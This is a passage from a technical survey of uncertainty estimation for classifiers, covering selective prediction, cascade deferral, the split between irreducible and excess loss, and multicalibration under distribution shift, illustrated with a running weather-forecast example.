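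Rabanser and Papernot argue that such swaps are rare, because two inputs have equal confidence only at isolated temperatures. That argument is weak, since the order stays reversed after the temperature passes such a point. Their experiment is better evidence that the effect is small. They trained three networks of different sizes on the 100-class photographs and compared four sources of confidence. Temperature scaling consistently lowered the calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which relabels doubtful examples as training proceeds, reduced the gap slightly. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced it most, because the average can reorder the inputs.

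Other kinds of calibration can worsen the ranking of inputs. Histogram binning gives every input in a bin the same score, so the choice among them becomes random. Vector scaling and Dirichlet scaling adjust each class separately, and Le-Coz and colleagues found in 2024 that both consistently worsened the ranking. Methods that calibrate a network during training may change both its accuracy and its ranking, so they could help or harm. Because the effect depends on the method, Zhu's and Galil's groups can both be right about the methods they tested.

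### Ranking error and the advantage of a loss predictor

If a classifier ranks its inputs badly, a separate loss predictor should be able to estimate the classifier's loss better than the classifier itself does. Rabanser and Papernot derive a bound on the ranking error from the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues, but their proof drops a factor of $1/c$, and the bound fails when the coverage $c$ is low. A direct argument gives a valid bound.

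Let $s$ be the classifier's confidence in its prediction and $\eta$ the true chance that the prediction is right. Let $\delta$ be 1 on inputs that only the best ranking would answer, −1 on inputs that only the classifier answers, and 0 elsewhere. The ranking error is then $\mathbb{E}[\eta\delta]/c$. The classifier answers the inputs with the highest $s$, so $\mathbb{E}[s\delta]\le 0$, and therefore

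$$\mathbb{E}[\eta\delta]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}[(\eta-s)\,\delta]\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(\eta-s)^2]}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]}.$$

Under zero-one loss, $\mathbb{E}[(\eta-s)^2]$ is the largest advantage any loss predictor can have, and $\mathbb{E}[\delta^2]$ is at most $2c$. Dividing by $c$ gives

$$\text{ranking error}\;\le\;\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{adv}/c}.$$

In the weather example, the best advantage is $0.2^2=0.04$, so the bound at 50% coverage is 0.4. The actual ranking error is 0.2. At low coverage, the ranking error can be large even when the advantage is small, because a few very safe inputs that the classifier fails to recognise barely affect the average.

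A loss predictor can have a large advantage over a model without ranking inputs any better. In the simulation by Bernhardt and colleagues, a loss predictor could have an advantage of 0.27 over the overconfident model, whose ranking is already as good as possible. A large advantage may mean only that the model's confidence is too high everywhere.

Rabanser and Papernot also trained loss predictors on the internal features of an 18-layer network and tracked the predictors' advantage during training. On the 100-class photographs, the advantage grew considerably for the plain network, with or without temperature scaling, but hardly at all for the ensemble. These results fit the theory, but the plots show only how much the advantage changed after the first pass through the data, so a flat line does not prove that the advantage was zero.

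### Top-class probability as a baseline

The simplest confidence score is the probability the classifier assigns to its prediction. Under zero-one loss, this score equals 1 minus the self-estimate, so ranking inputs by either one is equivalent. Many researchers have proposed replacements, but two benchmarks from 2022 gave little reason to prefer them.

The benchmarks measure success differently. Bernhardt and colleagues mainly use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5. In the weather example, even the true probabilities reach only 0.74, because the outcomes are partly a matter of chance. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, object that a method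 can raise its AUROC by making the classifier worse, if the new mistakes are easy to spot. They prefer the error rate on answered inputs, averaged over all coverages. For the 200 days, this average is 0.30 in random order and 0.16 with west-wind days first. Their measure rewards accuracy as well as ranking, so it suits someone choosing a whole system. The AUROC is better for checking whether the score itself has improved.

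Bernhardt and colleagues tested nine scores on six sets of medical images, from tissue samples of 28 by 28 pixels to retinal photographs of 512 by 512. The scores included:

- averages over networks with some units randomly switched off, or over three separately trained networks
- distances to training examples in the network's internal features
- ConfidNet, a second network trained to predict the probability that the first one gives to the true label.

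They kept the network design and training safeguards the same where possible, and repeated the training five times. No score consistently beat top-class probability. For example, combining three networks raised accuracy on kidney-cell images from 66.3% to 68.2%, but did not consistently improve error detection across the data sets. Although the AUROC exceeded 0.75 on every data set, the system missed a large share of the errors on most data sets when it flagged 20% of the correct predictions.

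Some of the comparisons are weak. The breast-ultrasound set has only 780 images, a fifth of them for testing. One of the nine methods was only 56% accurate on that set, compared with 74% for the ordinary network, so its failure may be due to poor training rather than a poor score.

Jaeger and colleagues covered more kinds of failure, with images that included tissue slides, wildlife photographs, digitally corrupted pictures and objects from classes absent from the training data. They compared scores from four research communities that had mostly tested their methods separately. These included scores from ConfidNet and from networks trained with an explicit option to abstain. Top-class probability performed best overall.

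Both benchmarks used image classifiers that are now old and small. The result is unsurprising for well-trained classifiers, because a score that uses the same inputs can beat the self-estimate only where the forecasts are wrong in some identifiable way. Ensembles may still be useful. Rabanser and Papernot found that ensembles narrowed the gap, though they used five networks rather than three and tested on different data.

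### Testing whether a prediction survives small changes

If a classifier calls a photograph a cat, but calls it a dog after a rotation of two degrees, the first answer looks unreliable. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, tested this intuition in 201 evaluations. They changed each image in six mild ways, such as rotating, blurring or compressing it. The consistency score combines the share of changes that left the label the same with the average change in confidence. It did worse than top-class probability in every family of models:

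| Models | Evaluations | AUROC, top-class probability | AUROC, consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained convolutional networks | 48 | 0.876 | 0.819 |
| Pretrained transformers | 36 | 0.891 | 0.855 |
| Networks trained fully on the test task | 42 | 0.920 | 0.904 |
| Thirteen models of mixed design | 39 | 0.865 | 0.778 |
| Networks with five output layers | 36 | 0.851 | 0.786 |

The six extra runs per image also made scoring 8 to 15 times slower. Temperature scaling barely changed the ranking, and the average AUROC of the pretrained convolutional networks stayed at 0.876.

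Kalita and Singh explain the failure with a short calculation. Call the difference between the two largest logits the lead. For another label to overtake, the fall in the winning logit and the rise in its rival must together make up the lead. If $d$ is the length of the vector of changes in all the logits, two of its components can add up to at most $\sqrt2\,d$. So the label can change only if

$$\text{lead}\;\le\;\sqrt2\,d.$$

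The original output already contains the lead, so the consistency score can add information only if $d$ tends to be larger for wrong predictions than for right ones with a similar lead. In the pretrained networks, $d$ separated right from wrong predictions among images with similar leads with an AUROC of 0.515, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance.

The score did help when something had made the network's confidence unreliable. On images with added visual noise, checking whether blurring changed the prediction separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.878, compared with 0.753 for the lead. Blurring removes some of the noise, so if the label changes, the noise probably caused the original label. But when Kalita and Singh trained a combined score on other kinds of corruption and tested it on noise, consistency added only 0.002. Using it therefore requires labelled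 examples of similar noise.

Averaging the probabilities over slightly altered copies worked better than measuring how much the copies disagreed. For the networks trained fully on the test task, the average reached an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for a single run. The thirteen mixed models showed no gain. Averaging may improve the self-estimate by improving the forecast itself.

### Handing over to a second model

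A classifier that abstains usually leaves the input to someone or something else, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how well the second party would do. In a *cascade*, a small model handles most inputs and passes the rest to a larger, more expensive one. Let $L_1(x)$ and $L_2(x)$ be the two models' expected losses on an input, and $c$ the cost of running the second. Keeping the input costs $L_1(x)$ and handing it over costs $L_2(x)+c$, so the best rule is to hand it over when

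$$L_1(x)-L_2(x)>c.$$

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, prove this for zero-one loss, where the left side is the second model's chance of being right minus the first's. Most cascades instead hand an input over when the first model's confidence falls below a threshold. Even if that confidence is exactly right, it gives only $L_1$, not the second model's chance of being right.

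Suppose the first forecaster now knows the wind and correctly gives 90% and 50%. It can pass half the days to a second forecaster. A confidence threshold always selects the east-wind days, but the best choice depends on the second forecaster:

| Second forecaster | Right, west / east | Overall accuracy if east-wind days go over | Overall accuracy if west-wind days go over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has satellite pictures | 95% / 95% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
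| Knows only the wind | 90% / 50% | 70% | 70% |
| Has radar facing west only | 99% / 50% | 70% | 74.5% |

Jitkrittum and colleagues show that a confidence threshold is as good as the best rule if ranking inputs by the first model's chance of being right also ranks them by the difference between the two models' chances. This is true if the second model is equally reliable on every input, like the forecaster with satellite pictures. The same is true of abstention when the fallback is always right.

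Confidence can be a poor guide to handing inputs over in the other two cases. If the second model's only input is the wind, it does no better on the doubtful days, because their outcome is a coin toss, and handing them over wastes money. A second model with radar is a specialist, but the threshold sends it exactly the days when it cannot improve the prediction. The first model's confidence may also be wrong when the inputs in use differ from the training data.

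Running both models and comparing their confidence would help with a specialist, but would take as much computation as using the second model every time. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore train a small network to estimate the difference in loss from the first model's output probabilities alone. In one version, each held-out example gets a target of 1 if only the second model is right, −1 if only the first is, and 0 otherwise. A regression on these targets estimates $L_1-L_2$.

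They compared these learned rules with confidence thresholds on image classifiers:

- *Specialist.* The first model recognised all 1,000 classes of a standard photograph collection. The second was larger and trained on every dog picture but on only a fraction of the others. When that fraction was small, the learned rules did better, especially when few images could be handed over. When the second model trained on all the pictures, confidence was highly competitive.
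- *Label noise.* In a collection with 100 classes, the training images of 10 or 25 classes received random labels. The learned rules gave higher accuracy over a wide range of hand-over rates, because they could keep hopeless images with the first model.
- *Shift.* Some classes had 500 training images each and the rest only 50, but the test set contained all classes equally. The larger model coped better with the rare classes, and the rule trained on the 1, 0 and −1 targets learned to send it those images. With equal training classes there was little or no gain.

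These results are curves from small image classifiers, tested under conditions chosen to expose the weakness of confidence. In ordinary use, a learned rule may add nothing to a confidence threshold. If the second model outputs the true probabilities, predicting its confidence means estimating those probabilities, which the first model is already trained to do. If the second model's errors can't be predicted from the first model's output, the best available estimate of the second model's accuracy is a constant, and the rule again reduces to a confidence threshold.

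A learned rule can also overfit. When the second model had trained on 8% of the non-dog pictures, its strengths were harder to predict, and a rule with hidden layers of only 64 and 16 units fitted its training examples well but failed to generalize to new images.

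## Telling ignorance from chance

A forecaster who says 50% may know that a coin is fair, or may know that it has either two heads or two tails but not which. Either way, the forecaster's estimate of their own loss is 0.25 under squared loss and 0.693 nats under log loss. Nobody can forecast the fair coin any better, but looking at the trick coin would reduce the loss to zero. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota et al., 2024) gives a medical example, in which a model puts the chance that a bone needs a cast at 50%. The X-ray may be truly ambiguous, or it may show a clear case that this model can't read but a better one could.

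### Irreducible and excess loss

The split of expected squared loss into chance, $p^*(1-p^*)$, and the forecaster's own error, $(p-p^*)^2$, carries over to every proper loss. The *irreducible loss*, $H(p^*)$, is what remains when the forecast is the true probability, and the *excess loss* is everything above that. Under log loss, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $p^*\ln\frac{p^*}{p}+(1-p^*)\ln\frac{1-p^*}{1-p}$. For the forecaster who says 70% on all 200 days, the split is:

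| Loss and wind | Expected loss | Irreducible | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, west | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Squared, east | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Log, west | 0.441 | 0.325 | 0.116 |
| Log, east | 0.780 | 0.693 | 0.087 |

Under zero-one loss the excess is zero every day, because no forecaster could improve on a prediction of rain.

Much of the literature uses "aleatoric uncertainty" for the irreducible part and "epistemic uncertainty" or "regret" for the excess. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) divides the excess into two parts. The first comes from a model family that doesn't contain the true probabilities, such as straight lines fitted to a curve, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. The second comes from limited data and imperfect training. For a calibrated predictor under squared loss, the average excess is the grouping loss, so it too depends on what counts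 as the input.

### Why one label per input is not enough

Suppose an archive records whether it rained each day, and describes each day in such detail that no two are alike. On days with a west wind, the true chance of rain might always be 90%. Or the recorded conditions might fully determine whether it rains, with rain on nine west-wind days in ten, in a pattern nobody has found. Either way, about 90% of the west-wind days in the archive will be wet, with no visible pattern. But the irreducible squared loss on those days is 0.09 in the first case and zero in the second.

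We can tell ignorance from chance if we assume that days with similar conditions have similar chances of rain, because we can then estimate the chance from how often it rains on similar days. *Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) notes that without such an assumption it is in general impossible to tell how close a model is to the true probabilities, and credits the result to a 2020 paper by Rina Barber. An audit with one label per day can therefore show, by splitting the days by wind, that the excess is at least 0.04, but it can't show that the remaining loss is due to chance.

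### Two labels for the same input

A second independent label for each input removes the obstacle. Imagine that someone could run each day's weather twice from the same conditions. Both runs are wet with probability $0.9^2=0.81$ on a west-wind day and $0.5^2=0.25$ on an east-wind day, or 0.53 on average. If the true chance were 70% every day, the figure would be $0.7^2=0.49$. The difference is the variance of the true probability:

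$$\mathbb{E}[(p^*)^2]-(\mathbb{E}[p^*])^2 = 0.53-0.49 = 0.04.$$

This hidden variance equals the excess squared loss because the forecast of 70% is the average of the true probabilities. For a miscalibrated forecast, a small change to the calculation gives the right answer. Multiply the two forecast errors on the same input. Since the labels are independent given the input,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-p)(y_2-p)\mid x\big]=(p^*-p)^2.$$

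With only one label, all we can do is square its error, and the result includes the effect of chance.

The method doesn't require a record of the wind, or any idea of what the forecaster has overlooked, but it needs more data than an audit by someone who knows what to check. In the example, the product of the errors has a standard deviation of 0.22, so its mean of 0.04 is two standard errors above zero after about 120 days.

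Nobody can rerun the weather, and Ahdritz and colleagues make the same point about health outcomes, which happen once per patient. But several doctors can read one X-ray, crowd workers can label one photograph many times, and a large model used to train a smaller one can answer the same question as often as needed. These labels must be independent. If the second doctor has seen the first doctor's report, the two will agree too often and the excess loss will look too large. Repeated readings, however, show the distribution of doctors' opinions, which may differ from the actual condition of the bone.

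### Training a model to predict pairs

Multiplying errors gives an average over many inputs. To get an estimate for each input, Johnson and colleagues train a model with ordinary log loss to output the joint probability of two labels. They then measure how much its forecast of one label improves when it is given the other. They compare this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answer, which helps only if the student doesn't already know the answer.

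Let $p(y)$ be the model's probability for label $y$, and $p(y\mid y)$ its probability for $y$ after seeing that the other label was $y$. The estimated excess is

$$V(y)=p(y)\,\big[p(y\mid y)-p(y)\big].$$

Seeing a head leaves the forecast at 50% for the fair coin, so $V=0$, but raises it to 100% for the trick coin, so $V=0.25$. In the weather example, one wet run raises the forecast for the other from 70% to $0.53/0.7$, or 75.7%, so $V=0.04$.

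Johnson and colleagues prove that if the joint forecasts are calibrated for pairs, $V$ equals the average squared distance between the forecast $p$ and the true probability $p^*$ among inputs that get the same output. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction $\beta$ of those inputs have a true probability more than $\sqrt{V/\beta}$ from the forecast. This guarantees that at least 95% of them are within 4.5 percentage points of the forecast when $V$ is 0.0001, but only within 89 points when $V$ is 0.04, which is too wide to be useful.

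The guarantee can hold even if the model is imperfectly calibrated. For two labels, Johnson and colleagues take held-out pairs, divide the product of the errors by the model's $V$, and average the results. If the average is 2, the model's estimates are half as large as they should be. Multiplying $V$ by an upper confidence limit for this average gives valid margins without assuming anything about how $p^*$ varies. Their demonstration used a million pairs.

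They tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs, each labelled by about fifty people. The aim was to predict how the annotators' labels would divide among ten classes. In a harder version, they added classes and scrambled the middle of each picture. These are the average squared errors that each method estimated and those it actually made, summed over the classes:

| Source of the estimate | Estimated | Actual | Estimated, harder | Actual, harder |
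|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, all uncertainty counted as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Disagreement among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| SNGP's own variance | 0.005 | 0.052 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| Pairs, ordinary network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, SNGP | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

SNGP is a network whose output layer approximates a Gaussian process, a Bayesian model of smooth functions. The eight networks' error nearly tripled on the harder pictures, but they disagreed with one another no more than before. Disagreement can't reveal a mistake that all the networks share. Pair prediction tracked the increase in error, with little or no loss of accuracy. The other methods trained on the same two labels per picture but treated them as separate examples, so pair prediction's advantage came from keeping the labels together.

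For long answers, the probability of any one sentence is small even if the model knows the facts, because there are many ways to phrase them. Johnson and colleagues instead use the ratio $C=p(y)/p(y\mid y)$, which divides the probability the model gives an answer before seeing it by the probability it gives the same answer afterward. A model that knows a digit of π and has five equally likely phrasings gives each one 20% both before and after, so $C=1$. A model that doesn't know the digit and always answers with just the number gives "seven" 10% before seeing it and 100% after, so $C=0.1$.

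For a calibrated model, the chance that an answer is one the true source would never give is at most $1-C$. This is because $C$ equals $(\mathbb{E}[p^*])^2/\mathbb{E}[(p^*)^2]$, where both expectations are taken over inputs the model can't tell apart. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this ratio can't exceed the share of those inputs on which $p^*$ is above zero.

For a small transformer trained on statements about the digits of π, the ratios mostly stayed within the bound. For digit 2,506, which the model had not learned, "That's an even number" had a ratio of 0.53, and "That's the number six" had 0.29. But some ratios exceeded 1, which is impossible for a calibrated model, and malformed answers occasionally had ratios around 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting answers whose ratio is far above or below 1.

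### More than two labels

Pairs of outcomes determine the mean and variance of the true probabilities, which are enough to calculate the irreducible squared loss but not the irreducible log loss. Suppose the true chance of rain were 100% on 31% of days and 57% on the rest. The mean would still be 70% and the variance 0.04, so pairs of outcomes would have the same distribution as in the weather example. But the average irreducible log loss would be 0.474 nats instead of 0.509.

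Ahdritz and colleagues extend the idea to any number of labels. Their predictor outputs a mixture, a distribution over possible probabilities. For the 200 days, the right mixture puts half its weight on 90% and half on 50%. A predictor is *higher-order calibrated* if, among the inputs that receive a given mixture, the true probabilities follow that mixture. Then the average of $H$ over the mixture equals the average irreducible loss on those inputs. Subtracting this average from the mean forecast's self-estimate gives the average excess loss. Here the split is $0.21=0.17+0.04$ under squared loss and $0.611=0.509+0.102$ under log loss. Like ordinary calibration, the guarantee covers groups of inputs, not single ones. Every day gets the same mixture, so the mixture doesn't show whether today's chance is 90% or 50%.

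A predictor can learn the mixture from *snapshots* of $k$ independent labels per input:

1. Group the inputs that receive similar forecasts from an ordinary classifier.
2. For each input in a group, compute the share of its $k$ labels that fall in each class.
3. Output the collection of these shares as the mixture for the whole group.

With two runs of each day, the share of wet runs is 100% on 53% of days, 50% on 34% and 0% on 13%. These shares are more spread out than the true probabilities because two labels are a tiny sample, so averaging $p(1-p)$ over them gives 0.085, half the correct 0.17. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that $k$ labels are enough to recover exactly the first $k$ moments of the true mixture, the averages of $p^*$, $(p^*)^2$ and so on up to $(p^*)^k$. Two labels are therefore enough for squared loss after a correction. For log loss, their method approximates the entropy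 by a polynomial, and a closer approximation needs more labels. The uncorrected mixture also approaches the true one as $k$ grows, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt{k}$.

The number of inputs needed rises steeply with the number of classes. For two classes and two labels per input, the bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 in the snapshot distribution, with 95% confidence, from about 1,000 inputs per group. For ten classes and ten labels per input, the labels have 92,378 possible tallies, and the same guarantee requires nearly 13 million inputs.

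They trained a network on 45,000 photographs with one label each, then used half of CIFAR-10H to build mixtures for 100 groups. That is about 50 pictures per group, far fewer than the bound requires, so the evidence here comes from measurements on the other half. The estimates of irreducible log loss became more accurate as $k$ grew, with a clear gain beyond $k = 2$. Part of that gain was inevitable because they averaged the entropy of the raw shares, which is too low when $k$ is small. The pictures with the highest ratio of excess to irreducible uncertainty mostly showed objects from odd angles or cropped closely, and people recognised them easily. Those with the lowest ratio were mostly blurred or ambiguous.

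### Subtracting an estimate of the irreducible loss

A trained loss predictor estimates the total expected loss. Lahlou and colleagues' method, direct epistemic uncertainty prediction (DEUP), subtracts an estimate of the irreducible loss from that prediction. In the weather example, this gives $0.13-0.09=0.04$ with a west wind and $0.29-0.25=0.04$ with an east wind.

The loss predictor needs only one label per input, but the term to subtract can't be identified from such data. Lahlou and colleagues consider three situations. If the outcome has no randomness, as in some computer simulations, the term is zero. If the experimenter can repeat a measurement on the same input, as biologists often can, the variance among the repeats estimates the term. Otherwise, they set it to zero and treat the total loss as a cautious upper estimate of the excess loss.

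A wrong guess can be worse than imprecise:

| Amount subtracted | West wind | East wind |
|---|---|---|
| True irreducible loss (0.09 or 0.25) | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Zero | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| The average, 0.17 | −0.04 | 0.12 |
| The forecaster's self-estimate, 0.21 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

With zero as the noise estimate, east-wind days seem to offer more than twice as much room for improvement as west-wind days, though the room is equal. Someone who used these figures to decide where to collect data would choose the noisiest days. Lahlou and colleagues accept zero for ranking inputs only when there is no reason to think that the noise varies much. Even with a good noise estimate, the room for improvement is calculated as a small difference between two larger numbers. If each is off by up to 0.02 in opposite directions, the result could be anywhere between 0 and 0.08.

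Where two labels are available, the subtraction is unnecessary. The average of the two squared errors estimates the total loss, and half the squared difference between the labels estimates the irreducible loss. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\tfrac12\big[(y_1-p)^2+(y_2-p)^2\big]-\tfrac12(y_1-y_2)^2=(y_1-p)(y_2-p),$$

which is the product of errors from before. A regression on this product estimates the excess loss in one step.

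The case for DEUP is strongest when the model family is wrong. Lahlou and colleagues show a Gaussian process that fits its data at both ends of an interval but is badly wrong in the middle. After five more data points, its estimated uncertainty is almost zero everywhere, because the estimate covers only the kind of functions the process was built to fit. A loss predictor trained on the model's errors is not limited to those functions and gives more reasonable estimates.

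### The objection to second-order training

Many methods try to learn a mixture from single labels by giving a network an extra output for how spread out the probabilities are. According to Johnson and colleagues, Viktor Bengs, Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman proved in papers from 2022 and 2023 that many of these methods do not reward the network for representing its uncertainty faithfully.

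A short calculation shows the problem. Let the mixture have mean $m$ and variance $v$. If training scores only the mean forecast, the loss doesn't depend on $v$, so the network can output any spread at all. If training instead averages the squared loss over the mixture, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[(y-q)^2]=(y-m)^2+v,$$

and the best choice is always $v=0$. The network learns to report certainty, however little it knows. Adding a term that rewards spread prevents this, but then the size of $v$ reflects the weight of the added term. Evidential networks, which use a regularised objective of this general kind, estimated a squared error of 0.053 on CIFAR-10H and made one of 0.430.

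Lahlou and colleagues reply that DEUP meets the concern because its loss predictor also uses information about the training data. When a model keeps learning, its error at an input depends on the data it has already been trained on, so they supply features such as how densely the data cover that region and how much a model's predictions vary there. Their tests confirm that the input alone isn't enough. Their reply answers the objection for the total loss, which anyone can observe on new examples and fit by ordinary regression, but it doesn't help with the irreducible loss.

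Pair prediction gives a more complete answer because it changes the data from single labels to pairs. Pairs of labels are observable, and log loss on them is strictly proper, so training rewards the right spread. In the weather example, a model that treats every day as 70% assigns probabilities of 0.49, 0.42 and 0.09 to two, one and no wet runs, but the true probabilities are 0.53, 0.34 and 0.13. Correcting them lowers the log loss by 0.018 nats per pair. This improvement is small, but ordinary loss minimisation can find it with enough data.

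The objection doesn't apply directly to Bayesian methods, because they take their spread from a prior distribution over models. But Ahdritz and colleagues point out that the usual guarantee for these methods requires the model family to contain the truth, which is hard to check. They suggest using higher-order calibration to test any method that outputs a mixture, whether or not its assumptions hold.

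### Abstaining by excess loss

A classifier that abstains when its total expected loss is high will refuse to forecast a fair coin, although nobody could do better. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) proposes abstaining based on expected excess loss, where excess loss is the classifier's loss minus the loss of a forecaster who knows the true probabilities. Each answer is given a penalty equal to its excess loss, and each abstention a fixed penalty $\delta$, so the best rule is to answer whenever the expected excess loss is at most $\delta$.

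The rule suits someone who can hand the input to an expert. If the second model in a cascade outputs the true probabilities, handing over the input reduces the loss by exactly the excess loss, ignoring the compute needed to run that model. Total loss remains the right criterion for someone who has no expert and wants to avoid mistakes.

A Bayesian forecaster's expected excess depends on the spread of the probabilities in its mixture. Under squared loss, it is the variance of those probabilities. Under log loss, it is their average divergence from the mean forecast. Under zero-one loss, it is the average top probability minus the top probability of the mean forecast. A forecaster who gives equal weight to a 90% and a 50% chance of rain has an expected excess of 0.04 under squared loss but none under zero-one loss, because learning the true chance would not change its prediction of rain. With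 the trick coin, the expected excess under zero-one loss is 0.5.

Franc and Paplham tested the rule on artificial data from cubic curves with known noise, across 3,000 trials. At every training set size, it left less excess loss among the accepted inputs than abstaining by total loss did. With little data, the two rules did almost equally well because ignorance made up most of the total. With more data, the total was mostly noise and was a poor guide to where the model was wrong. The test conditions favoured the rule, because the Bayesian model had the right family of curves and the exact noise level.

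### Scoring estimates against the realised excess

*Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) tests fourteen methods on real data by treating the annotators' labels as the true distribution. For each picture, the actual excess loss is then known. A method scores well if accepting the inputs with its lowest estimates leaves little excess loss. The paper compares the resulting ranking of methods with rankings from three tasks that researchers more often use. A correlation of 1 means the same ranking:

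| Data | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Choosing inputs to label | Abstaining by total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.18 or 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| Five specialist image sets (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| Faces labelled by apparent age | 0.64 or 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

(Where there are two figures, the left one is for unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data and the right one for those that don't.)

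A method that is best at detecting unfamiliar inputs or choosing inputs to label may therefore be poor at finding excess loss, and the reverse can also be true. On the specialist image sets, choosing inputs to label by their actual excess loss worked about as well as choosing at random, or worse. Standard scores such as entropy generally did better. Correcting a large error on one unusual image is worthwhile only if what the model learns from it applies to other images.

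The close agreement with abstaining by total loss depends partly on the data, because in most of these collections, inputs with a high total loss also have a high excess. On one set of plant images, when the networks trained on one label per image, excess made up 59% of the total loss, and the rankings by excess and by total loss had a correlation of 0.98. When the networks trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels, the share fell to 23% and the correlation to 0.25.

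The same overlap complicates a popular test of whether a method separates ignorance from chance, in which a method fails if its two estimates rise and fall together. On CIFAR-10H, the true irreducible and excess losses have a correlation of 0.87, so good estimates of them should also rise and fall together. On the two image sets where total and excess loss clearly differ, the best weighted sum of the typical method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal ordering than the better estimate alone.

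All these figures rely on a limited number of annotators. With $n$ labels per picture, sampling error adds $p^*(1-p^*)/n$ on average to the measured excess squared loss, which is 0.005 for a picture that splits annotators evenly and has fifty labels. Some of the specialist sets have only a few labels per picture, and in those sets the added error can be as large as the excess itself.

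## Inputs unlike the training data

A forecaster can pass every check on past records and still misjudge future losses. Suppose the climate changes, so that the wind comes from the east on 90% of days instead of half. The chance of rain is still 90% with a west wind and 50% with an east wind. The forecaster who says 70% every day still expects a squared loss of 0.21, but the average loss rises to

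$$0.1\times0.13+0.9\times0.29=0.274.$$

It now rains on only 54% of days, so the forecaster is no longer calibrated. Its errors for the two winds cancelled on the old records only because the winds were equally common.

The repaired forecaster, who says 90% with a west wind and 50% with an east wind, expects a loss of $0.1\times0.09+0.9\times0.25=0.234$ and incurs 0.234. East-wind days are harder to forecast, so the loss and the self-estimate rise together.

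A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to fit or check a predictor and the data it is used on. The change in the wind is a *covariate shift*, in which some inputs become more or less common but the chance of each label given the input stays the same.

### When only the mix of inputs changes

Let $w(x)$ be the share of input $x$ in the new data divided by its share in the old data. Here it is 0.2 for a west wind and 1.8 for an east wind. Under covariate shift, an average over the new data equals an average over the old data with these weights, so the self-estimate misses the new average loss by

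$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\ell(y,p)-H(p)]=\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[(y-p)\,w(x)\,H'(p)\big].$$

For the 70% forecaster, this is $-0.008$ from west-wind days plus $0.072$ from east-wind days, or $0.064$. The right side is a weighted average of forecast errors, and multicalibration keeps such averages small. If a predictor is multicalibrated for a class of weight functions that contains $w(x)H'(p)$, its average self-estimate stays right after the shift, even though nobody knew of the shift when fitting the predictor.

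The protection is weaker for groups that were rare in the old data. If a group grows from 1% of the inputs to 100%, its weight is 100. A weighted error of 0.001 on the old data can then become 0.1 on the new data.

*Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for the average outcome in a new population. The standard approach reweights the old labelled data to resemble the new population, which requires fitting new weights for every population. The paper shows that a single multicalibrated predictor does nearly as well in every population as the best reweighting from a chosen class. Its extra error is at most the multicalibration error plus a term for how badly the class fits the actual shift. The proof needs only weights that depend on the input. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Cui and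 colleagues, 2024) explains that if the weights may also depend on the forecast, the predictor remains calibrated in the new population. Its self-estimate is therefore right on average at every forecast value.

To test the idea, Kim and colleagues used one US health survey to estimate 15-year mortality in another, which had fewer old people. The death rate was 27.7% in the first survey and 17.6% in the second, so using the first rate for the second survey gives an error of 10.1 percentage points. Reweighting reduced the error to 2.4 points. A random forest reduced it to 1.1, and to 0.5 after a multicalibration repair. The repair also reduced the forest's error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but raised it from 0.5 to 2.2 points for people aged 75 and over.

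A second test, on voting, artificially exaggerated the difference between two populations. A repair based on linear regression worked well, but one based on decision trees left considerable errors when the shift followed a smooth formula, which step-like groups fit poorly. Multicalibration therefore guarantees little under a shift unless the groups resemble that shift. *HappyMap* (2023) extends the theory from averages to individual predictions and their uncertainty, but it also assumes covariate shift.

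### When the labels change or the inputs are new

Multicalibration on the old data gives no protection if the chance of rain itself changes. If it falls from 90% to 60% on west-wind days, the repaired forecaster still expects a loss of 0.09 on those days but incurs 0.33. A user who abstains only when the expected loss exceeds 0.2 would keep relying on these forecasts. (A similar change on east-wind days would leave the self-estimate right, but only because 50% is a blind spot of squared loss.)

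Reweighting also doesn't cover days with a south wind if the old data has none. The weight $w(x)$ would be infinite, and there are no labelled south-wind days to reweight. The forecast may be good on those days, but we can't confirm that from the old records.

Wu and colleagues extend multicalibration to changes in the relation between input and label by letting the weights depend on the label too. Meeting this stronger requirement can mean giving up useful information. Suppose that in a second town, the chance of rain is 50% with a west wind and 90% with an east wind, and both winds are equally common. The repaired forecaster from the first town expects a loss of 0.17 there but incurs 0.33. The forecaster who says 70% every day expects 0.21 and incurs 0.21 in both towns. A forecast based only on the wind must be 70% every day to be calibrated in both towns, so estimating its loss reliably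 in both means ignoring the wind. Some weight functions make the requirement impossible to meet. If the weight is the label itself, only a forecaster who knows every outcome in advance can meet it.

### Average confidence and a threshold

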